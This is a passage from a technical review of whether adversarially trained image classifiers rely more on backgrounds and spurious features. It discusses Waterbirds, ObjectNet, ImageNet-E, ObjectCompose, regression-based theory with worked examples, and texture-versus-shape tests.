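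The pattern was less regular in Wide ResNet50. With ℓ2 training at ε = 5, its absolute gap was 50% larger than the standard version's. But some robust versions had smaller absolute gaps than the standard one, and in some cases ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce reliance on the background. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi suspect that lower accuracy is part of the reason. They acknowledge that their theory doesn't cover these cases. It can explain why a model trained against ℓ∞ attacks would ignore a background cue, but not why it would use the background less than a standard model does.

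The older expectation is one possible explanation. If a standard model uses some fragile background patterns, adversarial training should stop it from using them, and training with an ℓ∞ budget does little to replace them with more robust background patterns. Nobody has tested this on the Wide ResNets.

The ℓ2 models of the five other convolutional architectures also had larger gaps than their standard counterparts.

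### Waterbirds and the retrained final layer

Waterbirds is a simpler dataset with a much stronger link between object and background. It consists of photographs of birds pasted onto scenes of land or water, and the classifier has to tell landbirds from waterbirds. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training images but only half of the test images. The gap of interest is accuracy on matching images minus accuracy on mismatched ones.

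Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi kept each ImageNet network frozen and trained a new linear layer on Waterbirds. All ten ℓ2 models and six of the ten ℓ∞ models had larger gaps than the standard model of the same architecture. The gaps again grew with the perturbation budget.

Like RFS, the score from the noise test on RIVAL10, the Waterbirds gap depends on what information a new layer uses from the frozen units. In the Waterbirds training images, the background alone predicts the correct label 95% of the time. Suppose a linear layer could tell the birds themselves apart with 97% accuracy using a standard model's units, but only 85% using a robust model's. Relying on the background would then improve training accuracy far more for the layer on the robust model, even if both networks represent land and water equally well.

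A larger gap could therefore come from poorer information about the bird, better information about the scene, or both. The first explanation is quite plausible, because robust models are worse at fine distinctions between ImageNet classes, many of which are bird species. Researchers could separate these explanations by training separate linear layers to recognise the bird and the scene, using images in which the two are unrelated.

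The proportion of matching images also matters. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi cite work by Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), who found that standard networks learn core features even when their final layer favours spurious ones. Retraining that layer on data without the spurious link greatly reduces the reliance on spurious features. A large Waterbirds gap therefore reflects both the frozen network and the biased training set. It is a useful warning to anyone who plans to reuse a robust network on a small dataset with typical backgrounds, but it doesn't show that the network has lost the bird's features.

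### Real photographs: ObjectNet against ImageNet-C

Pasted objects look artificial, so Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi also used ObjectNet, a set of photographs that paid workers took of household objects in their own homes. The workers placed the objects in unusual settings, such as a kitchen item on a bed, so many of the usual links between object and background disappear. ObjectNet shares 113 classes with ImageNet.

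Robust models do worse than standard ones on almost any set of images, so a low score on ObjectNet is weak evidence that they rely on spurious features. As a control, the researchers used ImageNet-C, which consists of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur or digital damage. These corruptions affect both the object and the background but don't change which objects appear with which backgrounds. For each model, the researchers divided accuracy on ImageNet-C and on ObjectNet by accuracy on ImageNet. The ImageNet-C ratio was roughly constant across models, but the ObjectNet ratio was lower for robust models than for standard ones, which the researchers attribute to reliance on spurious features.

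The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the background, because the workers who took ObjectNet's photos also showed objects from odd angles and in odd orientations. Laying a chair on its side changes how the chair itself looks, although Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi write that only spurious features are affected. If robust models recognise rotated objects poorly, their ratio will fall for reasons unrelated to context.

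The ratio also has the same weakness as the relative gap. If every model lost the same number of points on ObjectNet, the least accurate one would have the lowest ratio.

A fairer baseline is the score that a standard model with the same ImageNet accuracy would get. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) uses this baseline and finds that ordinary accuracy is a good predictor of accuracy on new kinds of photographs. The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. On one set of video frames, robust models scored 6.7 points higher on average than their ordinary accuracy would predict, but robust ResNet50s scored 8.5 points lower than the standard ResNet50. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi tested standard models with lower accuracy, such as ShuffleNet, but compared each with its own robust version rather than with a robust ResNet50 of similar accuracy.

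Finally, ImageNet-C is not a neutral control for these models, because adversarial training can make a network more tolerant of noise and blur, which would raise its ratio. If the ratio stays constant, this tolerance could be offsetting a general weakness on unfamiliar images.

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) introduced Spurious ImageNet, a collection of real photographs that show a spurious feature of a class but no object from that class. A model that doesn't rely on the feature should give the class a low probability. Every model trained only on the standard 1,000-class ImageNet was strongly affected, which suggests that the training images are the main source of the problem. The researchers found the features using a robust ResNet50, and the same features misled standard models. Robust and standard models therefore share many of these cues, and adversarial training probably changes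 how much models rely on them more than it creates new ones.

### Generated backgrounds

Image generators can paint a new background that fits the object's edges. *ImageNet-E* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) did this with a diffusion model, which produces an image by gradually removing noise. The study changed either the background or the object's size, position or orientation in 4,352 ImageNet photographs, mostly of animals. By a common measure of distance between sets of images, its random-background images were 15.6 from ordinary ImageNet photographs, compared with 35.0 for those in ImageNet-9.

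They compared a standard ResNet50, with 92.7% accuracy on the original photographs, and a robust one, with 82.0%. The loss as a share of the original accuracy is calculated here from their figures:

| Change to the image | Points lost, standard | Points lost, robust | Share lost, standard | Share lost, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler background | 7.3 | 4.8 | 7.9% | 5.8% |
| More complex background | 13.4 | 13.6 | 14.4% | 16.6% |
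| Random background | 13.3 | 15.3 | 14.4% | 18.6% |
| Object shrunk to 5% of the image | 21.3 | 25.5 | 22.9% | 31.1% |
| Object rotated | 25.1 | 32.0 | 27.1% | 39.0% |

The robust model lost somewhat more accuracy than the standard model with random backgrounds and less with simpler ones. Li and colleagues also compared several architectures and a range of ℓ2 budgets, and concluded that adversarial training does harm and that the harm grows with the budget.

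However, the largest differences came from changes to the object. Shrinking the object reduced the robust model's accuracy far more than the standard model's, even though it leaves the scene much as it was and a model that relied on the scene should cope relatively well. Robust models seem to be fragile under many kinds of change, which may partly explain their sensitivity to new backgrounds. The figures for rotated objects also strengthen the first objection to the ObjectNet result, since unusual orientations probably cause at least part of the lower ratio.

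Malik, Huzaifa and colleagues (2024), in *ObjectCompose*, gained more control over the new background by describing it in words. Their method has three steps:

1. A segmentation network outlines the labelled object.
2. A captioning network describes the scene, or the researchers write a description of their own, such as "a picture of a vivid red background".
3. A diffusion model paints everything outside the outline to fit the description.

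They tested ResNets from the public set of robust models. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet50 on 1,000 images, with backgrounds painted from the caption of the original scene, from descriptions of bright colours and from descriptions of textures:

| Training | Original | Caption | Colour | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98.5% | 93.9% | 88.2% | 85.5% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 0.5/255 | 95.2% | 87.9% | 70.8% | 69.7% |
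| ℓ∞, ε = 2/255 | 89.3% | 83.7% | 60.3% | 61.0% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 4/255 | 83.2% | 79.0% | 53.2% | 54.6% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 72.4% | 67.9% | 39.5% | 43.4% |

The models differed little when backgrounds were generated from a caption. The standard model lost 4.7% of its correct answers, and the robust ones lost between 5.0% and 7.7%. Coloured and textured backgrounds had a much larger effect on the robust models. With a coloured background, the robust model with ε = 8/255 lost 45% of its correct answers, while the standard model lost 10%. The ℓ2 models followed a similar pattern, although Malik and colleagues label some of them with budgets of 2, 4 and 8, which do not match those Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi list for the same public set of models.

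A caption usually describes a scene that suits the object, so these backgrounds keep much of the useful context. Malik and colleagues checked this indirectly by hiding the object and asking CLIP models, which match images to text labels, to name it from the rest of the picture. The models were right 20% of the time with original backgrounds, 25% with caption backgrounds and 6% with coloured ones. Going from caption to coloured backgrounds therefore removes context, a little like going from MIXED-SAME to MIXED-RAND. Robust models lose a lot of accuracy at this step, which fits the view that they depend more on context.

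The objection to grey fill also applies to these results, because a vivid red background is strange as well as uninformative. It is hard to tell from them how much of the loss comes from the missing context and how much from the colour.

The choice of images also favours the standard model. Malik and colleagues began with photographs that a group of standard networks, including a ResNet50, tended to classify correctly. The robust models had no such advantage and probably started with smaller margins. ViT-T, a small standard transformer, correctly classified 95.5% of the original images, almost the same as the robust model with ε = 0.5/255, and 67.1% of the images with coloured backgrounds, slightly below that model's 70.8%. A large loss of accuracy on coloured backgrounds is therefore not specific to adversarially trained models. Results on coloured backgrounds worsen steadily as the perturbation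 budget grows, which is better evidence of an effect of adversarial training, but accuracy on the original images also falls.

The researchers also adjusted the painted backgrounds to fool a standard ResNet50, whose accuracy fell to 2%. Robust ResNet50s scored between 11% and 18%, and Malik and colleagues conclude that adversarial training protects against adversarial backgrounds. But the standard ResNet50 is a poor comparison because the attack targeted it. The six other standard networks, which the attack did not target either, scored between 14% and 32%, so the robust ResNet50s had no advantage over them. Among the smaller ResNet18s, accuracy did rise with the budget, from 12% to 27% under ℓ∞ training.

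### Newer robust models

ObjectCompose is the most recent of these tests to include adversarially trained networks, and its robust networks are the ResNets from 2020. A limited search of papers from 2024 to 2026 found no test that replaces backgrounds for robust transformers, robust ConvNeXts (a modern family of convolutional networks) or adversarially fine-tuned CLIP encoders, although such models exist. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026), for example, fine-tunes CLIP on adversarial versions of web images and their captions. One of its models correctly classifies 56.1% of clean images and 35.1% under an attack with an ℓ∞ budget of 1/255, averaged over 14 datasets. An encoder like this would suit ImageNet-9 well because researchers could compare the same network before and after adversarial fine-tuning without training a new final layer.

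Recent background tests of standard models give some reason not to assume that the ResNet results carry over. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) tested an ordinary CLIP model with a ConvNeXt encoder on Waterbirds, without training it on that dataset's biased images. The model classified 75.3% of images correctly overall, but only 47.2% in the worst combination of bird and background. Its reliance on the scene, or its weakness on certain birds, therefore came from its original training.

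The type of test matters for newer models too. DINOv2, a family of transformers trained without labels on a very large image collection, did well in ObjectCompose, where its average accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 88.9% on coloured backgrounds. Yet *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) found that DINOv2 had a larger Background Gap than ordinary convolutional networks and transformers trained only on ImageNet. These results are compatible because a red background contains almost no information about any class, while a MIXED-RAND background contains cues to a particular wrong one. DINOv2 models are good at using such cues, and with the object hidden they still named it correctly in 39% of the original ObjectCompose images. A robust transformer could likewise appear to depend on the background in one test but not in the other.

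## Mathematical models of why robustness could raise background reliance

In the noise and background experiments, ℓ2 training usually made ResNets depend more on the background, but ℓ∞ training did so less consistently. To explain the difference, Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi work out their argument about divided attack budgets in a linear regression model. Wang, Pan and Wang later analysed a classification model in which ℓ∞ perturbations sometimes reduce reliance on spurious features. The main difference is that the standard model in the regression setting already ignores spurious features, so adversarial training cannot reduce its reliance on them.

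### A regression model with core and spurious features

The input X is a list of features that follow a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. The label is a number:

$$Y = \langle X, \theta^{opt}\rangle + W$$

Here W is independent Gaussian noise with variance σ_w², and the true weights θ^opt are zero for every spurious feature, so these features add no information about the label given the core features. In the ship example, a core feature could measure how much the picture contains something like a hull, and a spurious feature could measure how much water it contains. The amount of water correlates with the label only because it correlates with the hull.

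With unlimited data, standard training finds θ^opt and gives the spurious features no weight. In adversarial training, the attacker may change the features by any δ whose ℓp norm is at most ε, and the loss is the average squared error after the worst such change. Theorem 1 of Moayeri and colleagues gives this loss without the inner maximum:

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta) = c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2 + \big(c_1\sigma_\theta + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

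where

$$\sigma_\theta^2 = (\theta-\theta^{opt})^{T}\Sigma\,(\theta-\theta^{opt}) + \sigma_w^2, \qquad c_1=\sqrt{2/\pi}, \qquad c_2 = 1-c_1^2, \qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1$$

The quantity σ_θ² is the average squared error without an attack, and ‖θ‖_q is called the dual norm of the weights. The proof takes four steps:

1. Let r = Y − ⟨X, θ⟩ be the error before the attack. A change δ shifts the error by ⟨δ, θ⟩, whose size is at most ε‖θ‖_q by Hölder's inequality. The attacker can reach this limit and choose the sign that makes the error worse, so the worst squared error is (|r| + ε‖θ‖_q)².
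2. The average of this over the data is E[r²] + 2ε‖θ‖_q E|r| + ε²‖θ‖_q².
3. Since X and W are Gaussian, r is Gaussian too, with mean zero and variance σ_θ². Therefore E[r²] = σ_θ² and E|r| = c₁σ_θ.
4. Substituting these values and splitting σ_θ² into c₁²σ_θ² + c₂σ_θ² completes the square and gives the theorem.

The dual norm is the most that an attacker can move the model's output per unit of budget. It depends on how the model spreads its weights, as a comparison of two sets of weights with the same sum shows:

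| What the budget limits | Dual norm of the weights | Weights (1, 0) | Weights (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2: overall size of the change | ℓ2: square root of the sum of squares | 1 | 0.71 |
| ℓ∞: largest change to one feature | ℓ1: sum of absolute values | 1 | 1 |
| ℓ1: sum of all changes | ℓ∞: largest absolute value | 1 | 0.5 |

Spreading the weight over two features protects the model against ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, because an attacker must divide the budget to change both features. It does not help against an ℓ∞ attack, which can change each feature by the full budget.

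The theorem does not involve spurious features, and an attack alone does not make a model use them. Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani (2020) had already derived the ℓ2 formula for uncorrelated features of equal variance in *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression*. In that case, the weights with the smallest adversarial loss are the true weights multiplied by a single factor below one, so a spurious feature with a true weight of zero keeps a weight of zero. It gains weight only if it correlates with a core feature and can therefore partly substitute for that feature.

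### The five-feature simulation

To see what happens with correlated features, Moayeri and colleagues minimised the loss numerically for two core and three spurious features. A parameter η sets how strongly the two kinds correlate, and the label noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. They measured reliance on spurious features by the norm fraction over spurious features (NFS), which is the share of the squared weight that falls on the set S of spurious features:

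$$\mathrm{NFS}(\theta) = \frac{\sum_{i\in S}\theta_i^2}{\sum_j \theta_j^2}$$

With ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks, NFS rose with the budget. With ℓ∞ attacks, the model did not use the spurious features when they had the same scale as the core ones. When the researchers multiplied the spurious features by a larger constant, the ℓ∞ model started to use them, and NFS rose with both the constant and the budget. A larger scale makes the spurious features more useful under attack because the same budget changes them less relative to their normal range.

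Under a strong ℓ1 attack, NFS levelled off at the proportion of features that are spurious. This attack penalizes only the largest weight, so the model does best when all its weights are about equal. With two core features and three spurious ones, NFS would level off at 60%. This limit depends on the number of spurious features and hardly on how informative they are.

The researchers also compared a model that could use all five features with one restricted to the core features, then weakened the correlations by adding random noise to the process that generated the spurious features. Either model could have the lower loss on the original data, but the added noise always worsened the five-feature model's performance more.

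### A worked example with two features

In a made-up example that can be solved by hand, a core feature and a spurious feature each have a variance of 1, and the correlation between them is 0.8. The true weights are 1 for the core feature and 0 for the spurious one.

The loss in Theorem 1 depends on the weights only through σ_θ and the dual norm, and it increases with both. The best weights must therefore have the smallest error that is possible for their norm. For an ℓ2 attack, the weights with this property are the solutions of ridge regression, which minimises σ_θ² + λ‖θ‖₂² for some penalty λ. With correlation ρ, they are

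$$\theta_{core} = \frac{1+\lambda-\rho^2}{(1+\lambda)^2-\rho^2}, \qquad \theta_{spur} = \frac{\lambda\rho}{(1+\lambda)^2-\rho^2}$$

For λ = 0.5, the weights are 0.86/1.61 = 0.53 and 0.40/1.61 = 0.25, which puts about 18% of the squared weight on the spurious feature. The next table adds other penalties and the attack budgets that lead to them if the label noise has a standard deviation of 0.1, as in the five-feature simulation:

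| Penalty λ | ℓ2 budget ε | Core weight | Spurious weight | NFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 3% |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 18% |
| 1 | 1.05 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 26% |
| 5 | 1.38 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 36% |

These budgets are in standard deviations of a feature, so an attacker with ε = 0.87 is very strong. The effect is negligible for weak attacks, with NFS below 0.1% at ε = 0.1, but grows quickly as the budget increases. The RCS of the ℓ2 ResNets also dropped only at larger budgets, but this similarity is only suggestive because nobody knows how to convert a budget in pixel values into one in units of a network's features.

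The spurious weight peaks at 0.25 and then falls. NFS continues to rise only because the core weight falls faster. Like RFS and RCS, NFS is a relative measure, so a model can score as more reliant on spurious features even when its output responds less to them.

In this example, at ε = 0.87, the model with both features has an average loss of 0.63 under attack, while a model trained in the same way on the core feature alone has 0.78. But if the spurious feature stops correlating with the core feature, the loss without an attack is 0.29 for the model with both features and 0.09 for the core-only model. The spurious feature improves robustness to attack as long as the correlation holds. Moayeri and colleagues also tested this prediction on CIFAR-10 by tinting the images according to class.

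For an ℓ∞ attack, the same reasoning leads to the lasso, which minimises σ_θ² + λ‖θ‖₁ and so penalises each unit of weight equally, whichever feature it is on. If the spurious feature is multiplied by a scale s and the model uses only the core feature, with a weight t below 1, then adding core weight reduces σ_θ² at a rate of 2(1 − t), and adding spurious weight reduces it at a rate of 2 × 0.8s × (1 − t). The core feature gives the larger reduction for the same penalty as long as 0.8s is less than 1, so the spurious feature gets no weight until s exceeds 1/0.8 = 1.25, whatever the budget.

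Above that scale, the weights depend strongly on the budget. At s = 2, a budget of 0.82 gives weights of 0.50 and 0.125. When the budget reaches about 0.98, the core weight falls to zero and the model uses only the spurious feature. So ℓ∞ training can, in principle, produce a more extreme shift than ℓ2 training, which in this example keeps some weight on both features until all the weights vanish.

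NFS understates this shift because it ignores the scale of the features. With weights of 0.50 on the core feature and 0.125 on the spurious feature, NFS is 6%. But the spurious feature now has a standard deviation of 2, so a change of one standard deviation in it moves the output by 0.25, compared with 0.50 for the core feature. If these effects are squared, the spurious feature's share of the total is 20%.

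### Several core features

With more than one core feature, a single correlation no longer settles whether the lasso picks up a spurious one. Statisticians use the irrepresentable condition, given in *Constraints and Conditions* (2016) as

$$\|\Sigma_{21}\Sigma_{11}^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\theta_C)\|_\infty < 1$$

where Σ₁₁ holds the covariances among the core features C, and Σ₂₁ those between the spurious and core features. In the two-feature example, the left side is just 0.8s. If the condition fails, the lasso cannot select the correct set of features, a result that *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008) credits to several earlier papers.

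The condition explains one setting in the five-feature simulation, the scale of 3 that Moayeri and colleagues chose for the ℓ∞ attack in the test with weakened correlations. They used η = 0.25 in that test, which gives each spurious feature a correlation of about 0.32 with each core feature. The two-feature rule would put the threshold at a scale of about 3.2, the reciprocal of that correlation. The full condition puts it at about 2.85, because a spurious feature can stand in for both core features at once. A scale of 3 is therefore just large enough for the model to use the spurious features.

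### From features to photographs

In an image, the scale of a background cue would be the size of the change needed to make it indicate the wrong class. Moayeri and colleagues are therefore using feature scale to explain their mixed ℓ∞ results when they conjecture that backgrounds are harder to disguise in RIVAL10 than in ImageNet. They also mention that correlations between background and class are weaker in the more diverse dataset. These two explanations are hard to tell apart in the lasso example, because the threshold depends only on the product of correlation and scale.

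The conjecture doesn't fit the order in which the networks were trained. All of them went through adversarial training on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and the researchers then trained only a new final layer on RIVAL10. Their account of that step mentions no attacks. The scale of a cue among RIVAL10's ten classes therefore cannot have affected which units the networks learned under attack. It could still affect how the new layer uses those units, but Theorem 1 doesn't apply to that layer because it describes weights learned under attack. A proper test of the conjecture would require adversarial training on both coarse and fine classes.

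The dual norm also suggests that an ℓ2 attack can shift the average of a large region less than that of a small one, while an ℓ∞ attack can shift both equally. The regression model leaves out this difference because it treats each feature as a single number, whereas many cues in a photograph are spread over thousands of pixels. Suppose a model uses the average blueness of a region in a 224 × 224 image, where the object covers about 10,000 pixels and the background about 40,000. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 3 can shift the object's average by 3/√10,000 = 0.03 by changing all its blue values equally. The same attack on the background shifts its average by only 0.015. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 shifts either average by 0.031.

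ℓ2 adversarial training should favour cues that the model can average over a large area. ℓ∞ training gives these cues no such advantage. Because the background is often larger than the object, ℓ2 models could depend more on backgrounds even if object and background cues were equally strong in each pixel. Measuring the effect of adversarial training separately for large and small objects would test this, since the background's advantage should shrink as the object fills more of the picture.

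Moayeri and colleagues name two limits of their theorem. First, it assumes that core and spurious features are separate parts of the input, but an object's own colour can be a spurious feature. Backgrounds fit the assumption better. Second, the theorem describes the loss averaged over the whole distribution and doesn't cover training on a finite sample.

The regression model also differs from a deep network in that its features are fixed. The attacker changes them directly, and training only reweights them. A deep network learns its features, so adversarial training could make a core feature harder to attack, for example by replacing a detector of fine ribbing with a detector of the hull's outline. The network would then gain less from using the water. The regression model shows an incentive to use the background, but not how strong that incentive is when a network can also improve its core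 features.

### Training on a finite sample

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, supply part of the missing finite-sample analysis, though without separating core from spurious features. The first step of the proof above needs no Gaussian assumption and holds for every training example, so the loss on n examples is

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|y_i - x_i^{T}\theta| + \varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

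The link to ridge regression and the lasso is less exact here than in the Gaussian model. Ribeiro and colleagues prove the link for data with positive labels and centred features, if the weights are small enough, and show that it holds approximately when the features are distributed symmetrically around zero. In their test on records of 442 diabetes patients with ten variables each, ℓ∞ training and the lasso gave almost identical weights over a range of budgets, and both set some weights to zero.

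The most relevant result concerns models with more features than training examples, which can fit the training data perfectly in many ways. Up to a certain budget, adversarial training selects the perfect fit with the smallest dual norm. For ℓ2 training, ridge regression approaches the same solution as its penalty shrinks to zero. A small ℓ2 budget would therefore move such a model no further towards spurious features than a tiny ridge penalty does. The minimum-norm solution also usually gives some weight to spurious features that correlate with core ones, so the standard model in the comparison no longer ignores them.

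Some evidence suggests that the comparison with the lasso carries over to classification. *Concise Explanations of Neural Networks using Adversarial Training* (2018) shows that ℓ∞ training of one-layer models tends to concentrate their predictions on few input features. In image classifiers, ℓ∞ training did this with less loss of accuracy than adding a lasso-style penalty to standard training. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (2025) extends the linear results to kernel methods, a family of nonlinear models. But a model that uses few features may still use the wrong ones. In the worked example, at a scale of 2, training against a strong ℓ∞ attack leaves the model using only the spurious feature.

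### When ℓ∞ perturbations help

The regression model cannot explain why ℓ∞ training seemed to reduce background reliance in some Wide ResNets. The 2026 analysis by Wang and colleagues offers a possible reason. It builds on a model of ordinary training from *On the Effect of Key Factors in Spurious Correlation* (Wang and Wang, 2024), in which a linear classifier must separate two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1.

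The core feature forms a Gaussian cluster around +μ₁ for one class and −μ₁ for the other. The spurious feature forms clusters around +μ₂ and −μ₂, and it falls in the cluster that matches the label in a proportion ζ of the training examples. At ζ = 0.5 it carries no information about the label, and at ζ = 0.95 it matches the label about as often as the backgrounds in Waterbirds do. A feature is more separable when its two clusters overlap less. Its separability is m = μᵀΣ⁻¹μ, where Σ is now the covariance within a cluster. For a single feature with a variance of 1, this is μ².

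Because the core clusters overlap, a standard classifier benefits from the spurious feature even without an attack. How much it relies on that feature depends on the separability of both the core and spurious features. In an example from Wang and Wang, the spurious feature matches the label in 99.9% of the training data but only half of the test data. Test accuracy was 52.8% when the core feature had a separability of 2 and the spurious feature 5, 82.7% when both had 5, and 97.0% when the core feature had 5 and the spurious feature 2.

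Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the attack changes whenever the classifier does. Wang and colleagues replace it with a simpler procedure:

1. Train a linear classifier on clean data.
2. Shift every training example once, by the full budget, in the direction that most reduces this classifier's margin.
3. Train a second classifier on the shifted examples with their original labels.
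4. Compare the two classifiers on clean test data in which the spurious feature matches the label half the time.

They derive an equation for the second classifier's relative weight on the spurious feature and solve it numerically for many values of μ₁, μ₂ and ζ. Both kinds of perturbation can lower test accuracy when the correlation is strong and the spurious feature is more separable than the core one. ℓ∞ perturbations can raise accuracy over a wide range of separabilities when the correlation is moderate, and also under a strong correlation if the core feature is more separable.

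A simplified calculation shows why this pattern occurs. If the signs are flipped so that the correct label is always positive, the core feature averages μ₁ and the spurious feature averages (2ζ − 1)μ₂, because it sometimes points to the wrong label. If the first classifier gives both features positive weight, an ℓ∞ perturbation subtracts ε from both averages, so the smaller average shrinks by a larger proportion. ℓ∞ perturbations therefore make the second classifier rely relatively less on the spurious feature when (2ζ − 1)μ₂ is smaller than μ₁, and relatively more when it is larger.

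An ℓ2 perturbation instead shifts each feature in proportion to its weight in the first classifier. The spurious feature's weight is low relative to its average because the feature sometimes appears with the wrong class, which makes it more variable. The perturbation therefore removes a smaller share of the spurious feature's average than of the core feature's, and the spurious feature's relative weight rises.

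The following figures come from a made-up example that uses linear discriminant analysis, a standard classifier that weights each of these two features by its average divided by its variance within a class. Both features have a variance of 1 within each cluster. The ℓ∞ budget is 0.1 and the ℓ2 budget 0.14, following the square-root scaling that Wang and colleagues use. The last three columns give the spurious weight divided by the core weight:

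| Match rate ζ | μ₁ (core) | μ₂ (spurious) | Clean data | After ℓ∞ perturbation | After ℓ2 perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 1 | 0.217 | 0.181 | 0.233 |
| 95% | 2 | 1 | 0.378 | 0.354 | 0.382 |
| 95% | 1 | 2 | 1.023 | 1.073 | 1.071 |

The ℓ∞ perturbation reduces reliance on the spurious feature in the first two cases and increases it in the third, while the ℓ2 perturbation increases it in all three. The two theories therefore agree about ℓ2 attacks. They also agree that ℓ∞ attacks are most harmful when the spurious feature is stronger, whether strength means scale or separability. The 2026 analysis can explain a reduction because its standard classifier already uses the spurious feature. Standard ImageNet networks do too, so its starting point is more realistic in this respect.

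The evidence for it is still thin. Wang and colleagues tested it only on synthetic data with two features and a linear classifier. Their simplified procedure attacks a fixed classifier once, whereas adversarial training repeatedly updates both the classifier and the perturbations. They also ran ordinary adversarial training on the same synthetic data, with a new perturbation at every step, and found a similar pattern. In a few isolated settings, ℓ2 perturbations improved accuracy, which the researchers attribute to noise.

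Their theoretical analysis also uses very small perturbations, with ε = 0.01 for features with a variance of 1. In the first case of the table, perturbations of that size would raise accuracy on balanced test data by only about 0.03 percentage points. The calculation shows the direction of the effect, but the changes measured in ResNets are far larger. A stronger attack could also introduce the trade-offs of the regression model.

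Applying the theory to photographs would also require measuring how separable objects and backgrounds are, which Wang and colleagues describe as difficult. Without such a measure, almost any mixture of ℓ∞ results is compatible with the theory. For example, six of the ten ℓ∞ ResNets had larger Waterbirds gaps than their standard counterparts, but nobody knows whether the scenes were more separable than the birds for those six and less separable for the other four.

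Researchers could get around this by pasting the same birds onto land and water scenes, varying the match rate between 60% and 99%, and making either the birds or the scenes harder to recognise. They would then need to train whole networks rather than just a new final layer on each version, using both standard and ℓ∞ adversarial training. The theory predicts that ℓ∞ training reduces reliance on the scene at moderate match rates, but increases it at high match rates if the scene is easier to recognise than the bird.

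## Tests of texture, shape and fine detail

The experiments with noise and new backgrounds test where in a picture a classifier finds its evidence. Another line of research, some of it older, tests what kind of evidence the classifier uses, such as fine texture or overall shape. Most of this work on robust models dates from 2019 to 2023, and it consistently shows that they use less texture and more shape than standard models. This does not necessarily mean that they rely more on the object, because a network can stop using texture and still depend on the background.

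### The cue-conflict test

Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made images whose shape and texture belong to different classes. In one of them, a cat has the wrinkled skin of an elephant. People tend to call such a picture a cat, while a standard ResNet50 gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 64%. The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 pictures of textures, from 16 categories such as cat, boat and clock. They combined them by style transfer, which redraws one picture with the textures of another, and ended up with 1,280 test images. The score is

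$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{N_{shape}}{N_{shape}+N_{texture}}$$

where N_shape counts the images that a model assigns to the class of the shape, and N_texture those it assigns to the class of the texture. People had a shape bias of 95.9% and the ResNet50 one of 22.1%.

The shape bias formula leaves out every answer that matches neither class. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) tested a standard ResNet50 that chose the shape class for 11.7% of the images and the texture class for 48.4%. Its shape bias was therefore 11.7/60.1, or 19.5%. The other 40% of its answers matched neither class. Shape bias can rise just because a model gives fewer texture answers, even if it recognises no more shapes.

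Shape bias can also rise without adversarial training. When Hermann and colleagues added random noise to half of the training images, it rose to 30.7%. A combination of noise, blur, colour distortion, larger crops and longer training raised it to 62.2%.

### Robust models and texture

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained ResNet18s on two smaller sets of photographs, Caltech-256 and Tiny ImageNet. They then redrew the test images in the style of randomly chosen paintings, which destroys most of the texture but keeps the overall shape. To allow for differences in clean accuracy, they counted only images that a model had classified correctly before the change. They also included an underfitted standard model, about as inaccurate on clean images as some of the robust ones:

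| Training | Caltech-256, clean | Caltech-256, restyled | Tiny ImageNet, clean | Tiny ImageNet, restyled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3% | 16.8% | 72.0% | 7.3% |
| Standard, underfitted | 69.0% | 9.8% | 60.4% | 7.2% |
| ℓ2, ε = 4 | 74.1% | 22.5% | 64.2% | 21.1% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 1/255 | 79.1% | 22.1% | 69.4% | 18.3% |
| ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | 66.4% | 19.8% | 54.4% | 18.8% |

The underfitted model did no better than the fully trained one, so low clean accuracy doesn't explain the robust models' advantage. The advantage is clear on Tiny ImageNet and modest on Caltech-256, where the smallest ℓ∞ budget helped more than the largest. Every model still misclassified more than three quarters of the restyled images.

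Zhang and Zhu also cut images into squares and shuffled them, which keeps local texture but breaks up shapes. Robust models lost more accuracy than standard ones in most of these tests. With an 8 × 8 grid, all the models did about equally badly.

Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training*, ran the cue-conflict test on the public set of robust ResNets and on XCiT, a family of transformers. *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs* had already reported a shift towards shape in robust ImageNet networks in 2020. Gavrikov and colleagues give the share of all cue-conflict images that a model assigned to the shape class, which is not the same as shape bias. The table shows this share alongside accuracy on filtered images. The robust models have budgets of 3 (ℓ2) and 4/255 (ℓ∞):

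| Model | Training | Shape class chosen | Accuracy, high frequencies only | Accuracy, low frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | Standard | 19.6% | 32.7% | 37.7% |
| ResNet18 | ℓ2 | 44.3% | 24.1% | 35.4% |
| ResNet18 | ℓ∞ | 42.3% | 25.9% | 35.6% |
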